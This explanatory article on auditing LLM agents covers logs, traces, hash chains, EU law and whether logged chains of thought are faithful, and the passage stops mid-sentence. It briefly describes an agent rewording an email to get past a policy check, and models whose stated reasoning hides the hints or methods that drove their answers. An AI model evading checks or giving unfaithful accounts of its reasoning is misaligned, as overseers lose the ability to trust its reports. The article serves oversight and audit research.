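# Logging and Audit Tools for LLM Agents: Chain-of-Thought Logs, Feature Attribution and Memory Audits

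## What is an LLM agent, and what would it mean to audit one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and computes which words are likely to follow. An LLM agent is an LLM that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software describes a situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes in reply, reports the result and starts again. This lets an agent query a database, send an email or delete a file, and it can also keep notes that outlast a single exchange. Auditing an agent means working out afterwards, from trustworthy evidence, what it did, whether the rules permitted it and who is responsible for it.

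Researchers also use LLM agents as stand-ins for people. Agent-based modelling, an older technique from the social sciences, simulates many individuals to show how their interactions produce large-scale patterns. In older models, the individuals follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Gürcan (2024), in *LLM-Augmented Agent-Based Modelling for Social Simulations*, proposed agents that use a language model to play characters instead. Evacuations are an obvious subject because it would be unethical to endanger a real crowd to study its behaviour. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, spent about sixteen months with a university's emergency-preparedness team and built a simulation of a large campus gathering, which eventually grew to 13,000 agents.

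### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a town's civil-protection office simulates an evacuation with 1,000 resident agents for 50 steps, where each step is one turn of the loop. At step 12, the software sends every resident an order to leave. Resident 417 ignores it and is still at home when the run ends. An official who wants to use the results for a real evacuation plan asks why Resident 417 stayed.

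The plan depends on the answer. If Resident 417 distrusted the order, the office might change its wording or its sender. If the resident was waiting for a relative, better wording would achieve little. If the order never reached the resident, the simulation has a fault and the office can't learn anything about people from this case.

Working systems come close to this. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger et al., 2026) simulates a fire in a small grid-shaped town, where an agent with little trust in the authorities may ignore a first text alert. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu et al., 2026) places its agents in a public plaza with a moving attacker. Each agent has a persona, a written character description that influences its decision without prescribing it, so a resident who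 disobeys is not necessarily malfunctioning.

### One turn of the loop

At step 12, for example, the software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. Resident 417's prompt contains the general instructions that every resident gets, a persona (retired, lives alone, little trust in official alerts), the evacuation order, a few earlier notes fetched from storage, and the actions the resident can take.

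The model then writes a chain of thought, text in which it works through the problem before it acts. For Resident 417 it reads: "My sister said she would come by this afternoon. If I leave now, she will find the house empty. I will wait." *ReAct* (2022), which proposed interleaving reasoning with action, treats such a thought as an action that does not affect the outside world and so produces no observation.

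The model then writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names an action and its details, here a message to the sister. The model only writes the line, and the software either executes or rejects it. In Ma and colleagues' system, for example, the model picks a destination, and a separate engine accepts it only if the agent can reach it across ground it has already observed. The result returns to the model as text, in this case "message delivered, no reply".

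Last, the software writes to memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software must store outside the model anything the resident needs to remember, and include it in a later prompt. Designers choose what to keep. Ma and colleagues leave out their agents' reasoning text, which keeps the prompts compact. An agent with that design would see at step 13 what it had done at step 12, but not the reasoning it wrote at the time. If the official asked it at step 50 why it had stayed, it would compose a new explanation.

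Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a whole run as a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the run. The state sₜ is what the agent has to go on at step t, the action aₜ is what it does (a tool call, for instance), and the observation oₜ is what comes back, from which the next step starts. The run ends in the state sₙ. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey, add two lines that connect the symbols:

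aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here π is the decision rule, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. The ∼ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. "Update" computes the new state from the old state, the action and the observation. For Resident 417, s₁₂ includes the order, the persona and the notes, a₁₂ is the message to the sister, and o₁₂ is the report that she has not replied.

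Raza and colleagues count working memory and retrieved text as the state. Under that definition, states, actions and observations all pass through the surrounding software, which can store them. But τ does not include how the model, π, chose action a₁₂ in state s₁₂.

### Why an agent's log does not contain the cause

Suppose the residents instead followed a written rule to leave if trust in the sender multiplied by perceived hazard exceeds 0.5. The log shows a trust of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.6 for Resident 417. An engineer can multiply them to get 0.18, which explains why the resident stayed. She can also say what would have changed the outcome, since a trust of 0.9 would have given 0.54 and the resident would have left. Real programs are messier, and some faults take good engineers weeks to find, but engineers can read the code, and the log and code together are usually enough to find the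 cause.

An LLM agent has no such line of code. Its developers train the model on large amounts of text, and the model acquires its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these methods are encoded in the billions of computations the model performs for every word, and that they are inscrutable to the developers. An agent's log holds the model's inputs and outputs. Access to the model's parameters would add billions of numbers, none of which is a readable rule about evacuation orders.

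Running the step again is of limited help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs from one run to the next, so Resident 417 might leave on the second try. Even a rerun that reproduces the decision exactly doesn't show why it was made.

Sometimes, though, the reason for an agent's output is easy to find. Ma and colleagues instruct their agents in the prompt that seeing an armed attacker or a motionless body is strong evidence of danger, and after such sightings 99.6% of the agents' assessments read "danger". The instruction largely explains this result. When the agents had only remembered evidence, the share of "danger" assessments differed by as much as 26.5 percentage points between populations with different mixes of personalities. The persona text is the obvious explanation, but the agents'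 fear levels could also be responsible, because an agent's neuroticism score both shapes its persona and sets how strongly the engine raises its fear level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of the persona.

### Four questions for an auditor

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper derives three questions from this case, and the official's question about Resident 417 is a fourth.

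- What happened? Did the order reach Resident 417 at step 12, and what did the resident do in the 38 steps that remained?
- Was it allowed? The office's rules might let residents disregard an order but forbid them to act on information that they never received.
- Who or what was responsible? The candidates include the person who wrote the persona, the designer of the general instructions, the supplier of the model, the software that delivers messages, and another agent whose message persuaded the resident.
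- Why did the agent choose it? For Chaduvula and colleagues this means asking why the agent took this action now, relative to the alternatives available in that state.

With good records, an auditor can establish what happened, but can determine whether it was allowed only if the records contain the facts that the rule mentions. Nian and colleagues class a case as undecidable when a needed field is missing. To assign responsibility, the auditor often also needs to know why the agent acted as it did. If Resident 417 stayed at home because of the persona's line about official alerts, the line's writer bears some responsibility. If a neighbour's message was decisive, the auditor would next examine that neighbour's own trajectory.

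*Auditable Agents* distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, which is that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence. Nian and colleagues divide it into five dimensions. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did and judging it. A system can therefore be auditable even if nobody ever audits it, and an audit can fail because the system didn't leave enough trustworthy evidence. A dashboard that shows an agent running and calling tools may still lack information an auditor needs, such as who approved an action.

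This scheme does not cover the reason for a decision. Nian and colleagues want an audit's verdict to include the action, its context, whether it complied, the component responsible and how the record is protected. An evacuation simulation could supply all of that for Resident 417 without answering the official's question. Nian and colleagues note that a trace, a log with linked entries that let a reader follow one event to the next, shows what each step did but not what it relied on. Their scheme is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that they have not yet completed an audit of any deployed system.

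### Records and explanations

The surrounding software, not the model, writes the event log, which records model calls, tool calls, results, approvals and errors. A record is true if the event took place as described. An explanation is a claim about why something took place, and it can be wrong even when every record around it is right. A logged chain of thought is awkward because it is both a record and an explanation. The log shows that the model wrote the sentence about the sister, but not whether the sister had anything to do with the decision.

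A record of what an agent produced is easily mistaken for an explanation of why it acted. Mendoza and colleagues present a log entry from step 28 of their simulation, in which an agent named Isabella notes heavy traffic, assigns the situation an urgency score of 0.20 and decides to leave. They read this as a causal chain in which the perception affects the score and the score triggers the decision. The entry shows that the model produced these items together, but the claim that one caused the next is an interpretation. Supporting it would take an experiment, such as removing the traffic and rerunning the step several times.

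Gürcan saw it as an advantage that LLM agents can explain their actions in plain language to researchers, officials and the public. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. The agents' explanations are easy to read, but their value depends on how faithful they are as well as how plausible.

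A sum shows how far apart they can be. Anthropic researchers looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two computations in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit exactly. When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method that children learn at school, in which one adds the units and carries the 1. The explanation is perfectly plausible, and it would be a correct way to do the sum, but it does not describe what the researchers found. (Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the picture of the inside is itself incomplete.)

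Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasons. The judge can't detect the problem by reading carefully. People who rate explanations are rating plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model had reached its decision would not need the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that researchers have no true explanation to compare with, and that the size of the models and the secrecy around many of them rule out most direct inspection.

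There are reasons to expect the gap in agents too. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to the computation behind either, and asking for an explanation may change the decision. This doesn't prove that a particular explanation is false, and experiments on logged reasoning have had mixed results. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation short enough to read must leave something out. A user needs to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for the purpose. A faithful explanation may also reveal a bad decision, which is a good outcome for an auditor.

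### Three tools

The chain-of-thought log is the easiest source to obtain and the first that most people will open. It records the reasons the model wrote down before it acted. For Resident 417, the recorded reason involves the sister. Chaduvula and colleagues regard such text as necessary but insufficient, and trust it more when an auditor matches each stated intention with the tool call and result that followed. Even if the text is not fully faithful to the model's reasoning, it can be useful if it lets an observer predict or detect what the agent does, a property researchers call monitorability.

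Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the model's output, without relying on the model's own account of its decision. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple model that imitates the large one near a single input, then takes the scores from the simple model. In the evacuation example, the parts might be the order, the persona's line about official alerts and the sister's message. If the persona's line scored high and the sister's message scored low, the auditor would have reason to doubt the chain of thought.

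A memory audit examines what an agent's memory received, returned, changed and lost, and how this affected the agent's actions. Its purpose is to find out what the agent knew when it made a decision and how it came to know it. Suppose Resident 417's store holds a note about a false alarm two years earlier, and the software put this note into the prompt at step 12, but the chain of thought never mentions it. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would miss the note. Differences in what agents know can accompany very large differences in outcome. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, 89.5% of the agents who knew of a usable exit got out, compared with 1.05% of those who did not. They reconstruct each agent's memory as a graph after the run, so that a reader can trace a decision to what the agent knew at the time.

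### Who needs the answers

The official in the example has real counterparts in the team that Li and colleagues worked with, which decides how many volunteers to deploy at a graduation ceremony, where they stand and which exits to favour under which threat. The simulations came to shape the team's volunteer training and evacuation procedures. Managers face the audit questions when an agent acts in their firm's name, as in the email example. Regulators, according to Raza and colleagues, need documentation and incident records that they can check against the law, while people affected by a decision need to know what it means for them and how to contest it.

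Most of these readers cannot inspect a model, and their background affects what they will believe. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. A civil-protection official knows a great deal about evacuations but may know nothing about language models. The official can judge whether waiting for a sister is a plausible reason to stay, but has no comparable way to tell whether it is why Resident 417 stayed.

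## What must a log contain for an agent's actions to be reconstructed?

To find out why Resident 417 stayed at home, the official must first establish what happened to that resident. That depends on what the simulation's designers chose to record. They have to choose before the run, because an auditor cannot later recover a fact that left no trace.

### One log entry

The entry below covers Resident 417's turn at step 12.

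| Field | Value | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | r417-s12 | Lets other entries point to this one |
| Parent event | order-s12, the sending of the evacuation order | Shows which earlier event led to this turn |
| Agent | Resident 417, persona text version 3 | Shows who acted, and under which character description |
| Time | Step 12; 14:05:32 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Model | Supplier's release of 1 June 2026; temperature 0.7 | Shows which model and settings to use in a rerun |
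| Prompt | Hash 9f2c…; full text in a separate store | Confirms that a copy of the prompt is genuine |
| Retrieved memories | Note 31 (false alarm two years ago); note 88 (sister plans to visit this afternoon) | Shows which notes the prompt contained |
| Model's reply | Chain of thought about the sister, then a tool call | Separates what the model wrote from what the software did |
| Tool and arguments | send_message; to: sister; text: "Are you still coming? I am at home." | Shows exactly what the agent asked for |
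| Result | Message delivered, no reply | Shows what came back |
| Approval | Not required for private messages | Shows whether a person had to agree, and did |
| Previous entry | Hash 41be… | Helps to reveal later changes |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. The office can keep the long prompt elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. An auditor who later receives the prompt can hash it again and check that the two hashes match. Nobody can recover the prompt from its hash, so the log is of little help if the office loses the text.

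The approval field has a value even though the message needed no approval. If the field were empty, the auditor couldn't tell whether approval was unnecessary, was required but not given, or was given but not recorded by the software. The retrieved memories are just as easy to leave out, and without them the log wouldn't include the note about the false alarm.

### Traces and spans

Software rarely writes such an entry in one piece, because one component fetches the notes, another calls the model, another delivers the message, and each writes its own line. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops a common format for such records, warns that log lines usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from.

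Engineers solve this with spans. A span is the record of one unit of work. A sample from OpenTelemetry has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and three identifiers: its own, that of the trace it belongs to and that of its parent, the span that started it. A program can put the spans of a trace together from these identifiers even if different machines wrote them. For Resident 417, the result might look like this:

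```
order-s12                 send evacuation order
└─ r417-s12               Resident 417's turn
   ├─ fetch notes         2 notes returned
   ├─ call model          reply received
   ├─ send message        delivered, no reply
   └─ write memory        1 note stored
```

OpenTelemetry describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, so its links have a direction and never form a loop. A reader can start from the unanswered message and follow the links up to the order.

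Parent links don't record what the model relied on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, propose adding other kinds of links, such as one from a claim to the evidence that supports or contradicts it. They distinguish support from influence, because a false note can cause an action without justifying it. Note 31 might have kept Resident 417 at home even if the old false alarm was not evidence about today's danger.

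### What the common standard records

Programs that write to the same log need to use the same field names. If one program records the model under "model" and another under "llm_name", a search on either field misses the other program's entries. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that specify field names and what to record, including a set for generative AI.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, version and conversation, and for the model's settings. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response, for example "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", because a general name may not show which release was used. It also has a field for the seed, a number that makes a rerun more likely to give the same result but doesn't guarantee it.

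The conventions are much more sparing about the content of what an agent reads and does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation for every tool call, plus the type of error if the call failed. It recommends recording the tool's name. The arguments, the result and any documents the agent retrieves are logged only if a developer opts in. Instructions, prompts and outputs are not recorded by default because they are often large and sensitive. The list of fields for a tool call includes none for approval.

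With these defaults, the log would record that Resident 417 called send_message at step 12, how long the call took and that it returned no error. It would not contain the recipient, the wording, the missing reply or either note. That may be enough for an engineer looking for a slow component, but an auditor needs more, so the office would have to switch on the opt-in fields before the run and add its own approval field.

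The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and has moved them to their own repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, says the move happened in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. The field lists described here predate the move, and Wang reports that the newer conventions also cover planning and memory operations. An auditor comparing two logs therefore needs to know which version each one follows.

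### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging format designed for agents, with a Python package to produce it. The package wraps each of the agent's public functions in another function, which writes an entry when a call starts and another when it finishes or fails. Developers don't have to change the agent's own code. The records fall into three groups, which the paper calls surfaces:

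- Operational records describe the function calls, with a summary of the arguments, the duration and a summary of the result. For Resident 417, they would show the call to send_message starting and finishing.
- Cognitive records hold the text that passes to and from the model, including any plan or chain of thought. The sentence about the sister belongs here.
- Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems such as databases, websites and files. The lookup that returned notes 31 and 88 belongs here.

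All three records include a time, the agent's name, and the trace and span identifiers. An auditor can therefore compare the sentence "I will wait" with the notes that preceded it and the message that followed it. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend making this comparison before trusting an agent's stated reasons.

The "cognitive" surface stores text that the model wrote. Its name therefore overstates what it records, as does AlSayyad and colleagues' description of it as capturing the agent's internal deliberations. The package can separate the reasoning from the answer only when the reply marks it off in a recognisable way. The records are also limited as evidence, because the operational entries hold summaries that may omit important details, and because a logging failure never stops the agent. Letting the agent continue is sensible for a service that has to keep running, but it means the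 agent can act without any record.

AlSayyad and colleagues claim low overhead without reporting measurements. Wang and colleagues list the paper as a non-archival workshop poster that has not been through peer review. The paper's division into three surfaces is a useful checklist for designing a log, but nobody has yet shown that audits based on it succeed more often.

### Five dimensions of auditability

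AgentTrace starts from what software can capture. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to deliver, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The letters stand, in order, for the action, its context, the compliance finding (ν, the Greek letter nu), the responsible party and the protection of the record (σ, sigma). Each of the five dimensions of auditability supplies one of these parts.

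**Action recoverability** supplies s. An action can appear in a log without enough detail to reconstruct it, so Nian and colleagues use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log contains for those actions. Suppose Resident 417 makes 20 tool calls and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one. If all 20 calls appear but each entry has only the tool's name and the time, the auditor can't tell what any of the calls did. The coverage is 20/20 = 1, and the fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4.

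**Lifecycle coverage** supplies c. In the paper's example of an agent that emails customer information, suppose a policy check blocked the first draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the new version. If the log contains only the database query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell that the agent reworded the email to get past the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the log records and how much it misses, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand. If a log contains no retry, either none happened or it wasn't recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper leaves it as an open problem.

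**Policy checkability** (ν) is whether a program could determine from the log alone that the agent followed a given rule. It depends on the log containing the relevant actions and phases.

**Responsibility attribution** supplies r. The chain behind Resident 417's message has four links: the message service delivered it, the resident requested the delivery, the simulation software started the resident's turn, and an official launched the run. If the log identifies only the service and the resident, the recovered depth is two, and the action does not count toward attribution completeness, which includes only actions whose whole chain is known. When several agents produce an outcome together, the chain becomes a network, which is harder to recover.

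**Evidence integrity** supplies σ. The other four dimensions depend on it, because even a detailed log is of little use if someone could have changed it without being detected.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five are necessary because each can fail while the other four hold, but they acknowledge having no formal proof that the five are sufficient. A run counts as auditable when its measures reach thresholds chosen by the deployer, and they give no guidance on choosing them. A claim that a system is auditable therefore means little until the deployer states which thresholds and rules it is using.

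### Why one missing field can defeat an audit

Suppose the civil-protection office requires a duty officer to approve the evacuation order before the software sends it. After the run, the official wants to know whether the officer did so. The log has 50,000 entries for the residents' turns (1,000 residents × 50 turns) and one for sending the order, but none has an approval field.

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* deals with this situation. Let π be a rule, here "approval before sending". Let F_π be the set of fields that the rule needs, and S_π the set of steps whose records could help to decide it. For a step s, let F̂(s; L) be the fields about s that an auditor can recover from the log L. If some field in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then

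π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable": the log supports neither "complied" nor "violated".

In the example, F_π contains the action, the time of sending, the approval and the time of approval. S_π contains the sending of the order and any step at which an officer might have approved it. The proof compares two sets. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every field in F_π to appear somewhere in the records of those steps:

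F_π ⊆ ⋃ F̂(s; L), taken over all s in S_π

The union on the right contains the action and the time of sending but neither approval field, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. A simulation ten times as large would produce half a million entries of the same kind and leave the union unchanged.

If the designers had recorded approvals, the times when the officer approved the order and the software sent it would have been enough to tell whether the office complied. For an order sent at 14:05, the office complied if the officer approved it at 14:03, but not if the approval came at 14:09.

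Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from how they define a required field. But a designer can use it before a run. For each rule, the office can list the facts needed to settle it and check that the log will record each one. If the log can settle three of the office's four rules, the paper's measure, the structural policy decidability rate, is 3/4. No one can settle the fourth rule by analyzing the log after the run, because the missing field left no trace in it.

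This works only for rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues contrast them with a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", where somebody must still judge what would identify a person, even when the record is complete.

### How a log can reveal tampering

An administrator can change an old entry in an ordinary database table without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues place a log kept in such a table at level 0 on an integrity scale that runs to level 3.

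At level 1 the log is append-only, meaning entries can be added but not deleted or reordered. The storage system enforces this, which guards against accidents and ordinary users, but the reader has to trust whoever runs the storage because nothing in the entries would reveal a change.

A hash chain, level 2, builds the check into the entries. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it:

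hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. In a toy example, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The initial hash is 0, and the entries are 12, 30 and 45.

- h₁ = 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- h₂ = 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 17
- h₃ = 7 × 17 + 45 = 164, which leaves 67

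Suppose someone now changes the middle entry from 30 to 31. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 18 instead of the stored 17, and then 74 instead of 67. The first mismatch shows where the log was changed. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find an edit that leaves the hashes unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

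A forger with access to the whole log can also change the entry and recompute every later hash, which produces a valid chain. Digital signatures (level 3) make this harder. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. A forger without the secret key can't sign the altered log. But if the office itself holds the key, it can rewrite its own log and sign the new version.

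An outside witness closes much of that gap. After each step, the office sends the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator, who stores them with the date. The witness doesn't need to see the log. If the office later rewrites an entry from step 12, every later hash changes, and the log no longer matches the witness's records. Deleting entries from the end also creates a mismatch. The office can still falsify an entry before it sends the next hash, so frequent reports leave less time for this. Signing the whole log at the end of the run would be much weaker because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature can't certify what happened to the record before it was signed.

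Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect what entered the log, but they don't show that the log is complete. If the software in the toy chain had never recorded the middle event, the entries would be 12 and 45, and the hashes would be 12 and 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 32. This chain is as valid as the original, and a witness who receives 32 has no reason to object. To find a missing event, an auditor needs a second record from another source. If the message service counts 1,000 delivered orders and the simulation log shows 999, one is missing from the log. If the two counts agree, that is good evidence that no order is missing, provided that the same fault could not have removed an order from both records.

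Recording calls between the model and its tools also reduces omissions. Nian and colleagues describe a program that does this, Aegis, which some of them developed. It inspects each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In their tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records the full arguments, the output and the decision in signed, hash-chained entries, with a median delay of about eight milliseconds per call. Calls are unlikely to escape the log unless they reach a tool without going through Aegis.

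Such protection seems to be rare. Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches they compared, and Wang and colleagues found few reports of it. Wang and colleagues caution that they may have missed some systems because they collected their 71 works by following citations from a chosen starting set.

### What public agent code looks like

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six prominent open-source projects to see how far ordinary agent software is from these requirements. The projects include the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as well as Generative Agents, a small-town simulation similar to the evacuation example. The scanner, Agent Audit, looks for known patterns of weakness in code without running it. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted text from the language model without checking it, which could let an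 attacker run commands or extract data.

These findings concern security, and the scanner didn't measure how many actions each project logs, whether the logs include approvals or whether anyone could alter them. Nian and colleagues argue that security and auditability are connected, since a system that accepts unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is a fair reason to expect poor auditability, but a project could have many security faults and detailed logs, or the reverse.

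The count of 617 findings also needs some caution, because only 134 fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 raw findings, and an automatic filter set aside 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the false alarm rate may not be the same for the six projects, but the result shows how far a raw count can exceed the number of real faults. Members of the same group also wrote the scanner, and they call for independent replication. The study did not cover commercial systems, which may have better internal logs.

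### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the logs controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

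The Act doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. Article 12 gives a minimum list of fields, including the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, it doesn't specify prompts, retrieved memories or approvals, and it doesn't require hash chains or witnesses. A provider might therefore argue that its log meets Article 12 even if an auditor couldn't use it to answer many questions.

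The duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A simulation that only helps an office to draft a plan may fall outside both groups. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under the December 2027 date.

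### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

Even a log about a fictional persona like Resident 417 can contain personal data, because the office might have based the persona on a survey of real residents. An agent that answers customers has real names in almost every prompt. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Auditors, however, want full prompts that nobody can alter. If the office writes a real resident's details directly into a hash-chained log, it can't erase them later without breaking the chain.

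The usual solution is to keep the text out of the chain. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content externally and recording a reference to it, which also allows stricter access controls. If the log holds only the prompt's hash, the office can delete the prompt without invalidating the chain. A hash alone can still reveal the text, because anyone who suspects that a field holds one of 1,000 residents' names can hash all 1,000 and compare. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text and delete both together.

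Deletion still limits what the auditor can reconstruct, and by Proposition 1 the limits depend on which fields are deleted. An office could keep times, identifiers and approvals for years and delete the free text after a few months. It could still prove that a duty officer approved the evacuation order and that the order reached Resident 417. But the persona, the two notes and the sentence about the sister would be gone, and the official needs those to investigate why the resident stayed. Nian and colleagues list redaction, selective recording and restricted access as possible compromises, but they have not established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

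## Does a logged chain of thought tell you why the agent acted?

If the office kept the free text, the official can read the sentence about the sister, which gives a sensible reason for staying at home. How much weight that sentence deserves depends partly on where it comes from, because "reasoning" in a log can mean four different kinds of text.

### Four kinds of logged reasoning

A model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. Reasoning written before an action can therefore influence that action, although it doesn't always do so.

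A provider's summary condenses reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. Any influence on the action came from the hidden text, so an auditor who reads the summary also has to trust that it includes any reasoning that affected the action.

A reason field is an extra field in a tool call where the model writes why it is making the call. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) shows how to add one with Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programmers. Spring AI adds a field such as "innerThought" to each tool's description, and the model fills it in along with the tool's usual inputs. Spring AI then logs the reason and can remove it before running the tool. In Tzolov's example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam, and the model's call to a weather tool lists the city first and the reason second. If the model wrote the fields in that order, it had already chosen the tool and the city when it wrote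 the reason. Tzolov presents the feature as a way to see why a model makes its decisions, but doesn't test whether the reasons are faithful.

An explanation requested afterwards, such as one that Resident 417 composes at step 50, comes too late to have influenced the action.

### What providers let a customer log

Many agents run on models that a provider hosts and customers reach through an API, a channel for requests from other software. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, as of November 2026, customers who use its API pay for reasoning tokens and can see how many the model used, but can't read them. The API can return the tokens in encrypted form so that the customer's software can send them back with a later request. By default, the GPT-5.6 models also use the available reasoning from earlier turns, so part of the agent's state is then text that the customer can store but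 not read.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, for safety reasons. In a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff confirms that o3 sometimes omits even the summary, particularly when a request includes tools, as an agent's requests nearly always do. The same reply mentions improved summaries for the GPT-5 models.

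Anthropic says customers never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They can receive a summary, but many models default to "omitted", which returns an empty field. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists this default for Claude Mythos Preview, which returns summaries on request. An office that never changed the setting would log an empty field for every resident. It should also log the setting, so that a later auditor can tell why the field is empty.

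Customers have more access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software running the company's open-weight models can return the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's hosted models do not provide.

A developer can ask any model to write visible reasoning before each tool call, and log it. But a model that also produces hidden reasoning may have selected an action before it writes the visible text. In that case, the visible reasoning may have no more influence on the action than an explanation written afterwards, even though it appears before the action in the log.

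Suppose Resident 417 runs on an open-weight model and the sentence about the sister is raw reasoning, which is the best case for an auditor. Most of the experiments below use raw reasoning, and their results may not apply to summaries.

### Does the reasoning admit to using a hint?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a cue in the prompt, confirming that it changed the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that models followed misleading cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

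Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts these results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models from nine developers. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced the model.
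4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly depends on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint:

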